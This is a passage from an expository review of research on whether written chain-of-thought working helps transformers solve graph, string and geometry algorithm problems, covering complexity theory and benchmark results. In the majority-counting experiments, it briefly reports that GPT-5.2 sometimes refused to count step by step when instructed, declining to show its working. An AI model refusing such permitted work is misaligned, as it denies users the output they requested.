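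Their experiments distinguish this explanation from a rival one, that models trained on worked steps simply receive more information. They trained small transformers from scratch on answers alone, on working followed by answers, or on "hints", where the model learned to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back before answering. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, like following five cups through a shell game. Models without working mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing one of five, and only those that wrote out the partial results did well. Adding numbers modulo 7 is easy to do in parallel, and on that task even shallow models with hints handled sequences of moderate length.

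Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, come closest to the textbook. They studied dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving a series of smaller ones and storing the answers, as the grid for edit distance does. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and width can write out the whole table and then the correct answer, under three main conditions:

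- the number of entries is polynomial in the size of the input;
- each entry depends on a fixed number of input symbols and earlier entries;
- a small network can approximate the rules for filling in an entry and moving to the next.

Edit distance and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list both meet these conditions. Feng and colleagues proved that models that answer directly can't solve some dynamic programming problems if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Their example is testing whether a string fits a given grammar, so the proof doesn't rule out a direct answer for edit distance.

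They tested that case experimentally. They generated a million training examples for each task and difficulty level, and the average string length for edit distance ranged from 12 to 20. Three-layer transformers trained on examples that showed the working were nearly perfect on edit distance, increasing subsequences, arithmetic and linear equations. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with up to five layers.

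Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems when their allowance for working rises from about n tokens to about n^1.01, and that the same holds at every larger scale. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. It does not identify the additional problems, so it does not establish how much working a graph search needs.

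### How short the working can be

Minimum lengths of working for particular problems are harder to prove. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves some for an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position. Deciding whether the number of ones in a bit string is odd, multiplying two numbers and finding a median all need working whose length is at least proportional to the length of the input. Deciding reachability in a graph without cycles needs at least on the order of E log V tokens, for E edges and V nodes. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of all these limits.

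*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different limit, the amount of information that can move through the network while it produces one token. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the input in two at any point and allows information from before the split to reach the answer in only two ways. The network can pass on a summary of *a* bits, computed without seeing what comes after the split, and attention can look up at most *b* individual tokens from before the split, chosen in light of what comes after it. The model puts no other limit on computation. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, wherever the split falls.

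Deciding whether the number of ones is odd is easy in this sense, because one bit is enough to summarize the first part. Looking up the item at a given position is also easy, because it requires attending to only one token. Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, the *majority* problem, is hard, because the summary would need a count that grows with the list.

The proof constructs two inputs that the model cannot tell apart but that have different answers. Suppose the summary has two bits, so it can take four values, and consider five first halves, 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. At least two of them must produce the same summary. If those are 0001 and 0011, append 0111 to each as the second half. The first input then has four ones out of eight, which is not a majority, and the second has five, which is. A model that relies on the summary gives the same answer for both and gets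 one wrong. A suitable second half exists for any other pair too.

The model could still detect the difference through attention. To prevent this, Tomlinson and colleagues make the first half much longer and work out which positions would attract the most attention. They fill these positions with tokens that both inputs share, so the model cannot use its b look-ups to distinguish the inputs.

With written working, the model can attend to b new tokens at every step. The proof therefore has to hide the difference at every step, which takes a number of shared tokens proportional to the length of the working. If the working grows more slowly than the input, a long enough input can contain all of these shared tokens. The model then receives the same information at the first step in both cases and writes the same token, and this repeats at each later step until it reaches the same final answer.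 A model with fixed bandwidth therefore needs working at least proportional in length to the input.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove this for three problems:

- **Majority:** the working must grow at least in proportion to the list, and a method that counts bit by bit needs on the order of n log n tokens.
- **Triplet matching:** the question is whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some modulus. The minimum is again proportional to n, and a known method achieves it.
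- **Reachability:** the minimum is proportional to the number of edges, while the best known method takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes.

These last two figures are far apart in a graph with few edges. An ordinary breadth-first search removes V nodes from its queue and makes 2E neighbour checks, but it is an open question whether a fixed-bandwidth model can do the search with written working on the order of V + E steps. The known method repeatedly writes out the status of every node.

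Tomlinson and colleagues had to restrict their model to obtain these upper limits. The original version could copy out its input once and then solve any problem, including problems that no computer can solve. That is a reason not to take such idealisations too literally, although the minimum lengths hold in both versions.

Some hard problems need very little working. In *pointer chasing*, each entry of a list gives the position to visit next. In the list [4, 1, 5, 3, 2], following three pointers from position 1 leads to 4, then 3, then 5. One token per pointer followed is enough, however long the list is. Tracing a path back through a finished parent list is the same kind of task, so it may need far less working than the search that produced the list.

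The bandwidth model and the complexity classes disagree about several problems.

| Problem | In TC⁰? | Easy at fixed bandwidth? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number in a list | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No |
| Triplet matching | Yes | No |
| Following five cups through swaps | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Yes, with a seven-bit summary |
| Reachability | No, if TC⁰ and NL differ | No |

One theory attributes the difficulty of answering directly to limited depth, and the other to limited communication. Neither theory predicts every failure. For example, following the rearrangements is easy under the bandwidth model, but the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained could not do it without written steps. Reachability is the only task in the table that is hard under both theories, so graph search is the strongest case for written steps among the procedures considered so far.

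### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested two commercial models on their three problems. They used sizes 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 yes-cases and 250 no-cases at each size. With 500 cases, the standard error of a score is at most about 2.2 percentage points. In the majority lists, the numbers of ones and zeros differed by one, the smallest possible margin. The graphs had up to three edges per node.

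The first experiment compared GPT-5.2 with hidden reasoning on and off, without asking for working. The software restricted each reply to a single true-or-false field, so with reasoning off the model had to answer directly, without writing any steps. Its accuracy fell quickly to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three problems at low, medium and high effort, and the number of hidden tokens rose roughly in proportion to problem size.

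Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons a little, so its baseline was the minimum allowance of 128 tokens. Its accuracy also fell to the level of guessing at that setting and improved with a larger allowance. On majority and triplet matching, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for lists of 101 items, or roughly 80 to 90 per item. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% at the larger sizes.

Some tasks did not need written working. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 could almost perfectly find the largest number in a list and decide whether two bit strings were equal, both of which are easy at fixed bandwidth. With reasoning on, its token use on these tasks levelled off as the inputs grew. On a third easy task, finding the rightmost even number, token use rose with input size but stayed far below the level for the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model was compensating for difficulty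 tracking position.

In the second experiment, GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning was off, and the model had a text field to fill in before the answer. The prompt asked it to think step by step, to use exactly 50, 100 or 200 words, or to follow a stated algorithm. The direct condition had no such field, so the comparison measures the gain from written working. It cannot show whether asking for working helps a model that is already free to write.

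Written steps greatly improved accuracy on triplet matching and reachability. Accuracy stayed high whether the prompt simply asked for working or stated the algorithm, and the length of the working grew roughly in line with the size of the problem. Limits of 50 and 100 words allowed only part of this improvement, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at size 101. The word limits are better evidence for the theory than the growth in token use, because a model might write more on longer inputs without needing to, but the drop in accuracy under a short limit suggests that it needed the space.

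GPT-5.2 did badly on majority. It often gave a wrong total without counting, and sometimes it refused to count step by step even when the prompt told it to. In one such reply, it declined to show its working but gave the correct totals. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against revealing hidden reasoning caused the refusals. In another reply, GPT-5.2 correctly counted all 25 bits one at a time, so it was able to use the method.

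### From the theorems to a prompt

Proving that short, correct working exists does not prove that a model will write it, as the majority results illustrate. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Feng and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to do so, but they used a million worked examples per dataset, and they leave open how a prompt triggers working in an already trained model.

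The impossibility results have a different weakness, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that guarantees failure on certain multi-step tasks when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and L the number of layers. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. For a network of just one layer, the exponent on the right is 1/16, so n would have to reach 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens. Additional layers push the threshold higher still. The theorem describes a real bottleneck, but it cannot explain why a model fails on a graph of 51 nodes.

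These results also concern the worst case. They rule out a transformer that is right on every input, but one might still handle special cases "just fine", as the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine. In the majority problem, for example, the numbers of ones and zeros in a random list of 101 bits typically differ by about ten, so a rough estimate would often give the right answer. Tomlinson and colleagues tested only lists with a difference of one. Their reachability tests did include some easy cases, because random edges created shortcuts that left some reachable targets a single edge from the source.

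The theorems therefore don't show whether written steps help on a problem as small as the five-node graph. They do support a prediction that the gain from showing working should appear as problems grow, and sooner on tasks with long chains of dependent steps. The experiments on triplet matching and reachability agree with the first part of this prediction.

### When working does worse than a direct answer

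The second part faces a serious counterexample. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in the Harvard University study *Boule or Baguette?*, built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each comes with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false. They trained one group of models to write the proof before the verdict and another to give the verdict alone. The training statements had proofs up to the median length for their type, and the test statements had longer ones.

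Two properties of the task mattered. *Depth* is the number of steps needed to settle a statement, including any dead ends in the search for a proof. *Breadth* is the number of different statements of a given size. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad and mostly shallower sets. Models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets, and the gap was largest on the deepest one. On that set, a model with seven billion parameters was as much as 50 percentage points more accurate without writing a proof. The pattern held across three families of models.

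Much of the trouble came from models failing to finish long proofs. They generally made fewer wrong judgements, so the proofs seemed to help when finished. Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer followed chains of relations such as "A implies B, B implies C". Doubling the network's width doubled the depth that direct answers could handle, but increased the depth for answers with working by only about 40%. They attribute this to the longer text, which dilutes the information that the final answer depends on. They do not claim that the same mechanism explains the failures on logic.

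This is compatible with the theorems, which establish what some transformer could do, not what training produces. The statements in the deepest set are about fitting pigeons into a limited choice of holes, and their proofs can be exponentially long. But whether the pigeons fit is a matching problem, which textbook algorithms solve in polynomial time. The models were learning to write out a very inefficient procedure, and direct answers may have done better simply by avoiding it.

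The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, describes the result as direct answers beating "reasoning models" on long chains of steps. That claim is broader than the evidence, because the models tested imitated fixed proofs and never learned by trial and error to shape their own working, as today's reasoning models do. Every answer was also either true or false, which is easier to guess than a parent list. Still, a classical algorithm run on large inputs is a narrow, deep task in this sense, with one procedure and many steps. GPT-5.2 successfully wrote working for reachability at 101 nodes, but the logic results give a reason to doubt that it would keep succeeding as graphs grow.

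## Results on graph, string and geometry problems

Many studies have compared language models' answers to graph problems with and without working. Far fewer have done so for string problems, and almost none for convex hulls. In 2023, the graph studies mostly added an instruction or worked examples to the prompt of a model that would otherwise answer briefly. More recent ones often switch a reasoning mode on and off instead. A reported gain therefore means something different from one study to the next, so each figure needs to be given with its baseline.

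### Early results on graphs

In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) built NLGraph, a collection of eight kinds of graph problem described in words. They mainly tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which predates reasoning models. They posed each problem alone, with a request to show working but no examples (in the style of Kojima and colleagues), and with a few solved examples that gave either only the answers or the reasoning as well. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three of the tasks.

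| Task | Nodes | Problem alone | Request for working | Examples, answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two nodes connected? | 5–10 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| | 11–25 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| | 26–35 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Is there a cycle? | 5–10 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| | 11–25 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| | 26–35 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 53.3 |
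| Shortest path, edges with lengths | 5–10 | 29.4 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 63.9 |
| | 11–20 | 21.0 | 7.5 | 26.0 | 29.5 |

On connectivity, asking for working lowered accuracy on small and medium graphs and raised it on the largest. Average accuracy fell by about two points, from 73.31% to 71.30%. The paper prints the first average as 71.31%, but this is probably a misprint, because the three scores behind it average 73.31%. Adding reasoning to the examples made almost no difference.

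Connectivity may be a poor test of whether showing working helps. When Wang and colleagues built special cases out of chains and cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to each other), accuracy fell by more than 40%. They suspect the model was judging partly by how often the text mentioned each node. A shortcut like that can let a model score well on direct answers without searching the graph.

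On the cycle task, text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50% at every size when the prompt contained only the problem. Half of the graphs had a cycle, so the model was probably giving the same answer every time. Adding examples to the prompt fixed this. Including reasoning in the examples raised accuracy by about five points on the smallest graphs but lowered it by seven or eight on the larger ones. The larger sets had 600 and 400 problems, so the losses are probably not due to chance.

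Of these three tasks, adding reasoning to the examples helped most on shortest paths, where it doubled accuracy on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes. On graphs of 11 to 20 nodes, it raised accuracy by only 3.5 points over 200 problems, less than one standard error. The model could apparently imitate the method on small graphs but could not do so reliably on larger ones.

The request without examples looks disastrous on the same task, since accuracy on small graphs fell from 29.4% to 8.9%. But Wang and colleagues also awarded partial credit, and by that measure the score rose from 46.0% to 62.4%. A valid path earned 1/r, where r is one plus the number of shorter paths, so a path that wasn't the shortest could earn at most one half. If only 8.9% of the replies had contained a shortest path, the average credit could not have exceeded

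0.089 + 0.911 × 0.5 ≈ 0.545.

About a quarter of the replies must have contained one for the figure to reach 0.624. The problem also asked for the path's length, so the stricter measure probably rejected replies that gave the right path but a wrong or missing length. At least part of the apparent harm seems to come from the scoring.

In another NLGraph task, each node holds two numbers, and in every round each node replaces its pair with the sum of its neighbours' pairs. On graphs of 5 to 15 nodes, the model never got every final value right when given the problem alone, a request for working, or a solved example without reasoning. It solved 31% when the example included reasoning. The computational view would predict this gain, because each round depends on the last. But a request for working alone did not help, so the model also needed to see what the steps should look like.

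The model mostly scored lower with examples that included reasoning than with examples that didn't on two harder tasks: topological sorting (putting nodes in an order that respects one-way edges) and maximum flow (sending as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacity). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned to produce correct steps for these problems.

They also tried two prompts of their own. In one, they told the model to construct the graph before solving the problem. In the other, which they call algorithmic prompting, they described the steps of a suitable algorithm before the solved examples. These prompts improved performance by 3.07% to 16.85% across several tasks and settings, though the hardest problems remained unsolved.

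### Simple questions about graphs

Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, found that the zero-shot request lowered accuracy more uniformly. They asked the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM six elementary questions about graphs of 5 to 20 nodes, describing each graph in nine ways, from plain lists of edges to stories about friendships. These are the average accuracies over the nine descriptions.

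| Question | Alone | "Let's think step by step" | Examples, answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this edge exist? | 44.5 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| How many neighbours has this node? | 14.0 | 10.4 | 17.4 | 29.2 |
| How many nodes are there? | 21.7 | 14.6 | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| How many edges are there? | 12.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Which nodes are joined to this one? | 14.7 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
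| Is there a cycle? | 76.0 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 58.0 |

The request lowered the score on all six questions, while adding reasoning to the examples raised it on all six. I doubt Fatemi and colleagues' explanation that simple questions don't need several steps and so a simple prompt is enough, because the model counted edges correctly only 12% of the time. The cycle scores suggest a different explanation. About 82% of the graphs had a cycle, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%. PaLM's 76% without the request may mostly reflect a tendency to say yes. With the request, it scored 32%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Perhaps the steps led it to "no", or perhaps many of the longer replies contained no answer that the scorer could find.

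The gain from including reasoning in the examples also depended almost entirely on how the prompt described the graph. Reasoning raised accuracy at counting a node's neighbours from 15.4% to 71.2% when the prompt listed edges as pairs, and from 33.6% to 75.0% when it listed each node's neighbours together. With the other seven descriptions, accuracy barely changed and never passed 18%.

*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested eight models on 24 classical graph problems in four formats and also found that accuracy depended strongly on the format. The best format varied with the model and the graph. The effect was weaker in the strongest reasoning models but still present. A study that uses only one format may therefore find a gain from showing working that would not appear in another format.

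### GPT-4o on five graph algorithms

The NLGraph and PaLM tests mostly left the choice of method to the model, but in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024) specified the algorithm. Their benchmark, MAGMA, covers breadth-first and depth-first search, two shortest-path methods (Dijkstra's and Floyd-Warshall), and Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes. The problems come from the CLRS generator and use random graphs of 5 to 50 nodes, in which each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of sharing an edge.

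They ran GPT-4o once with instructions to give only the answer and once with permission to reason first, which is close to the comparison that matters here. They report that guiding GPT-4o through intermediate steps improved its performance significantly, and they show the result in a chart averaged over all graph sizes. The detailed figures in their appendix cover GPT-4o only when it could reason, so the gain in points can't be calculated from them for any algorithm or size. Those figures do show that GPT-4o did badly even with reasoning. The table gives the percentage of steps, including the last, that exactly matched the reference trace.

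| Algorithm | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 30.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| Depth-first search | 11.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Dijkstra | 30.3 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 20.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Prim | 13.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

These scores count matching steps rather than correct final answers, so they probably understate what GPT-4o could do. A model that immediately gives the complete list of reachable nodes fails every intermediate step, even if its final answer is correct. For breadth-first search on five nodes, GPT-4o matched only 12.5% of the intermediate steps. Including the last step raised the average to 30.3%, so the final answers must have been right more often than that.

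The required format was also hard to guess. The list of reachable nodes includes the starting node in one of the paper's sample problems but not in another. Taylor and colleagues note that all their models often left out the phrase required before the answer. Unlike the models they trained on the benchmark, GPT-4o had no chance to learn these conventions.

Small Llama and Mistral models were trained either on final answers alone or on the intermediate steps as well. For breadth-first search, training on answers alone was enough for good final answers, and the steps added nothing. Training on the steps helped more for Dijkstra, Floyd-Warshall and Prim, which take more steps. This fits the idea that working matters more on longer procedures. A major limitation is that each test prompt supplied the correct earlier steps, so a model never had to build on its own mistakes.

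### Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, provide the most detailed recent figures. They took 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes from real networks of streets, airports, co-authors and web pages, and used them for nine tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode, or "thinking", that can be turned on or off, so the same model can be tested both ways. Each model answered each problem eight times, and the score is the percentage of problems where the most common answer was right.

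On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the results table gives Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, an average of 63% with thinking and 10% without. The 63% is probably a copying error. The scores in that row match those of the larger Qwen3-32B, and a separate breakdown by task gives Qwen3-32B an average of 64%, which suggests that the figure belongs to the larger model. It would also be odd for Qwen3-8B to score 63% on these graphs when it scored 64% on graphs of 16 to 30 nodes and 27% on graphs of 51 to 80.

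Qwen3-32B is therefore the safer guide. The gap between its two modes first grew with the size of the graph and then shrank.

| Nodes | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 98 | 76 | 22 |
| 16–30 | 85 | 43 | 42 |
| 31–50 | 63 | 23 | 40 |
| 51–80 | 43 | 13 | 30 |
| 81–120 | 27 | 8 | 19 |

Thinking raised the score on every task at 31 to 50 nodes. The score rose from 32% to 66% on counting the nodes at a given distance from a start node, which breadth-first search solves. It rose from 20% to 76% on finding the size of the largest clique, and from 3% to 30% on the minimum spanning tree problem, which Prim's algorithm solves.

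Turning thinking off did not stop the model from writing steps in its visible reply, so these gaps do not compare working with answering directly. Zhang and colleagues told the models how to format the final answer but did not forbid working. They also classified Qwen3-32B's mistakes in both modes, and the categories include updating a value wrongly and leaving out part of a traversal, which a reply of one boxed number could not show. In the study of reasoning modes covered earlier, Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B never gave a bare answer when it had to produce a number itself, and eight of the nine tasks here ask for a number.

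So the 40-point gap at 31 to 50 nodes is better read as the advantage of long, trained working over ordinary visible working. Answers given without any working might well have scored below 23%. Majority voting may also have widened the gap, because it raises the score of a model that is usually right and can lower the score of one that usually repeats the same mistake.

Qwen3-235B comes in separate "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions, and the Instruct version has no thinking mode. On graphs with 31 to 50 nodes, the Thinking version scored 97% and the Instruct version 86%. The Instruct version scored 23 points higher than the smaller Qwen3-32B did with thinking on. Whether a model has a reasoning mode is evidently a poor indicator of how well it can work through a graph problem.

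One of the printed replies shows how an omission in the working can lead to a wrong answer on a small problem. Qwen3-32B had to count the streets at distance four from Westwell Road Approach in a London network of fifteen streets. It correctly chose breadth-first search and found the first three levels without error. When it listed the neighbours of Ellison Road, it left out Cleveland Road, the only street at distance four, so it answered zero instead of one.

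The format of the graph affected this task as well. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen3-32B got the distance count right 67% of the time when given a list of edges and 100% of the time when given a list that grouped each street's neighbours together. This 33-point difference is about as large as the 34-point gap between thinking on and off, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance is "largely independent of input format". When the neighbours are grouped, the model doesn't have to search the whole list of edges at every step, and the Ellison Road reply went wrong in that search.

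### String problems

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of direct answers and written working for the two textbook string matchers. McLeish and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both matchers, but they always asked it to show its working and gave it a code interpreter. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks.

The clearest result is for edit distance, where Feng and colleagues found that written working gave a large advantage. But they trained their small transformers on that task alone, so the result doesn't establish how a general model would perform when prompted to show its working.

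GPT-5.2 could tell almost perfectly whether two strings of bits were equal without writing out any steps. Checking for a pattern at one position in a text is the same kind of comparison. Checking every position takes more work, but no position depends on the others, so a large model might answer short matching problems directly. In the table used by Knuth-Morris-Pratt, each entry builds on earlier ones, so I expect written working to help more when the prompt asks for that table than when it asks only where the pattern occurs.

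An older source of evidence is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, put three solved examples in each prompt, either with answers only or with reasoning. Averaged over all the tasks, the score of OpenAI's Codex rose from about 57% to 74% with reasoning. Several of the tasks are small algorithms, and the gains varied widely among them:

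- On deciding whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, accuracy rose from about 50%, the rate for guessing, to 96%.
- On completing a string of nested brackets, which requires keeping a stack of the open ones, it rose from about 47% to 57%.
- On sorting a list of words alphabetically, it fell from about 50% to 40%.

Following the moves requires only short updates to a position and a direction. Sorting words depends on individual letters, which a model doesn't receive separately because its input is split into tokens. Writing out the comparisons also means copying the words repeatedly, which gives more chances to leave one out. A task can therefore have many steps and still not benefit from this kind of working if the model does those steps badly.

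Both sets of prompts in BIG-Bench Hard contained examples, so none of these figures measures the effect of asking a model to show its working without giving it examples. Codex could also copy a procedure from the reasoning in the examples.

### Convex hulls

There is almost no direct evidence on whether showing the working helps models find convex hulls. McLeish and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Jarvis's march under the same conditions as the string matchers, so their results can't separate the effect of the working from that of the code. The graph results may be a poor guide because graph search, unlike Jarvis's march, involves no multiplication.

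It isn't obvious what a proper comparison would find. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points are always corners of the hull, apart from ties, so a model could pick these out directly and sometimes have the complete answer. Jarvis's march on twenty points with four corners takes about 80 cross-product tests. If a model got each test right 99% of the time, independently, it would have about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of getting them all right. If all twenty points were on the hull, the march would take about 400 tests, and the chance would fall to about 2%. Not every wrong test changes the hull, so the final answer would be right more often than this. Even so, direct answers could plausibly be more accurate on small sets of points, and both methods could fail on large ones.

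### Traces in CLRS-Text

CLRS-Text, the version of the CLRS benchmark for language models, covers string matching and Jarvis's march as well as graph search, but it is of limited use for the missing comparisons because its traces contain much less than the working a student would write. Each trace shows the successive states of the variable that becomes the answer and omits the algorithm's other variables.

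For breadth-first search, that means successive versions of the parent list. On the five-node graph from the beginning, with question marks for unknown parents, the trace would run through three changes:

[0, 0, 0, ?, ?], then [0, 0, 0, 1, ?], then [0, 0, 0, 1, 3].

This trace doesn't show the queue, so a model trained to write it still has to work out inside the network which nodes to expand next. The trace for Jarvis's march omits more, because it leaves out the cross-product tests that select each corner. These traces break a problem into stages but leave out much of the computation within each stage.

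The evaluation scores answers by exact match and does not allow tools, so models cannot run a program to get the answer. Models trained on the benchmark did well on problems similar in size to those in their training data and much worse on larger ones. This suggests that they had learned patterns tied to particular sizes rather than the general procedure.

These results don't measure how much showing the working helps, because the benchmark always includes the trace and has no matching condition without it. Researchers could easily add one by training a second copy of the model on the same problems with the traces removed, then testing both copies on the same new inputs. A third copy, trained on fuller traces that include the queue or the cross products, would show whether leaving these out matters.

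### Gains by size and number of steps

The next table lists the main comparisons, with scores rounded to whole percentages. The third column matters as much as the scores because the studies changed different things.

| Task and size | Model and source | What changed | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 5–10 nodes | text-davinci-003, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | reasoning added to examples | 31 | 64 | +33 |
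| Shortest path, 11–20 nodes | same | same | 26 | 30 | +4 |
| Cycle check, 26–35 nodes | same | same | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Summing neighbours' values, 5–15 nodes | same | same | 0 | 31 | +31 |
| Neighbour count, 5–20 nodes | PaLM 62B, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023 | request alone | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Neighbour count, 5–20 nodes | same | reasoning added to examples | 17 | 29 | +12 |
| Distance count, 31–50 nodes | Qwen3-32B, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | thinking switched on | 32 | 66 | +34 |
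| Largest clique, 31–50 nodes | same | same | 20 | 76 | +56 |
| Spanning tree, 31–50 nodes | same | same | 3 | 30 | +27 |
| 21 course problems | GPT-5, GTBench, 2026 | request added to hidden reasoning | 57 | 62 | +5 |
| Sorting words | Codex, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022 | reasoning added to examples | 50 | 40 | −10 |

No row of the table compares a model forced to answer directly with one free to show its working. In the two 2023 studies, simply asking for working hurt results more often than it helped. The large gains came from giving worked examples or from using a model trained to write long working.

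Problem size has a clearer effect than problem type. As expected, the gap between Qwen3-32B's two modes was largest at middling sizes, where problems were neither easy in both modes nor too hard in both. The gap peaked at smaller sizes for some tasks than for others. Zhang and colleagues class three tasks, including the spanning tree, as suited to greedy algorithms, which build an answer through a series of choices. On these, the gap rose from 33 points at 8 to 15 nodes to 65 at 16 to 30, then fell to 24 by 51 to 80. On tasks that mainly require checking many candidates, such as finding the node with the most neighbours, it was still 36 points at 81 to 120 nodes.

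This partly supports the prediction that showing working starts to matter at smaller problem sizes when each step depends on the one before. In the greedy tasks, a choice can rule out later ones, so the model has to keep a growing record of what it has done. Without thinking, it was already failing most of these tasks at 16 to 30 nodes. But errors can easily enter the record, which may be why the advantage of thinking also faded at smaller sizes.

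Showing working can also help when a problem has no long chain of dependent steps. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score on finding the highest neighbour count from 36% to 76% at 31 to 50 nodes, even though each node's neighbours can be counted independently. The number of dependent steps therefore can't be the whole explanation, and working also seems to help by giving the model somewhere to record many separate results.

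Larger graphs require longer prompts as well as more steps, and prompt length alone lowers scores. Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names, so that the text grew from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's score on finding the heaviest triangle fell from 100% to 22%, although the algorithm needed the same number of steps. Varying only the number of nodes therefore can't separate the effect of longer prompts from the effect of more steps.

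The graph size at which written steps help most also depends on the model. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily from 10 nodes to 10,000 for every model in every mode, but stronger models started to fail at larger sizes. With written steps, GPT-5.2 was still nearly perfect on reachability at 101 nodes, a size at which Qwen3-32B failed most of its tasks even with thinking on. The two results are not directly comparable, because the reachability graphs were sparse and the answers were yes or no. Still, a graph size that shows a large gain for one model may be too easy for a newer one, so a comparison from 2023 is weak evidence of which sizes would show a gain for a model released in 2026.

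## The view that the prompt must state the procedure

In the 2023 graph tests, asking for steps often lowered accuracy, while examples of the right steps often raised it. One explanation is that "show your steps" is too vague. A model can follow that instruction and still skip most of the algorithm, or leave out something a later step needs. On this view, accuracy comes from telling the model which steps to take and what to write down after each one.

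### Three prompts for one string-matching problem

A small example makes the difference concrete. Each of three prompts begins with the same problem:

> The text is c a b a b a a b and the pattern is a b a. Count positions from 0. List every position where the pattern begins, including overlapping matches.

A prompt for a direct answer adds one sentence:

> Reply with the list only.

A plain request for working adds this instead:

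> Write out every step of your working and run the procedure to its end. Put the list on the last line.

An algorithmic prompt gives the rules of the naive method:

> 1. Set s to 0 and found to an empty list.
> 2. Compare the pattern with the text from position s, one letter at a time. Stop at the first mismatch.
> 3. If all three letters match, add s to found.
> 4. Write one line with s, the letters compared, "match" or "no match", and found.
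> 5. If s is 5, write found on the last line and stop. Otherwise add 1 to s and go to step 2.
>
> Write a line for every value of s. Do not use "..." or "repeat".

The correct answer is [1, 3]. A model that follows the rules writes six lines, with eleven comparisons in all:

| s | Pattern letter and text letter | Result | found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a-c | no match | [] |
| 1 | a-a, b-b, a-a | match | [1] |
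| 2 | a-b | no match | [1] |
| 3 | a-a, b-b, a-a | match | [1, 3] |
| 4 | a-b | no match | [1, 3] |
| 5 | a-a, b-a | no match | [1, 3] |

In response to the plain request, a model might write only that the pattern appears at position 1 and again at position 3. The model has recorded none of the comparisons needed to find these matches, even though its answer looks like working.

Rule 4 requires a *state line* containing whatever later steps will need. Here that is the current position and the matches so far. For breadth-first search, it would be the queue and the list of parents.

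Some prompts go beyond a plain request by naming a method, but don't state the full procedure. One NLGraph prompt, quoted in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), is "We can use a Depth-First Search (DFS) algorithm".

### What the state line should record

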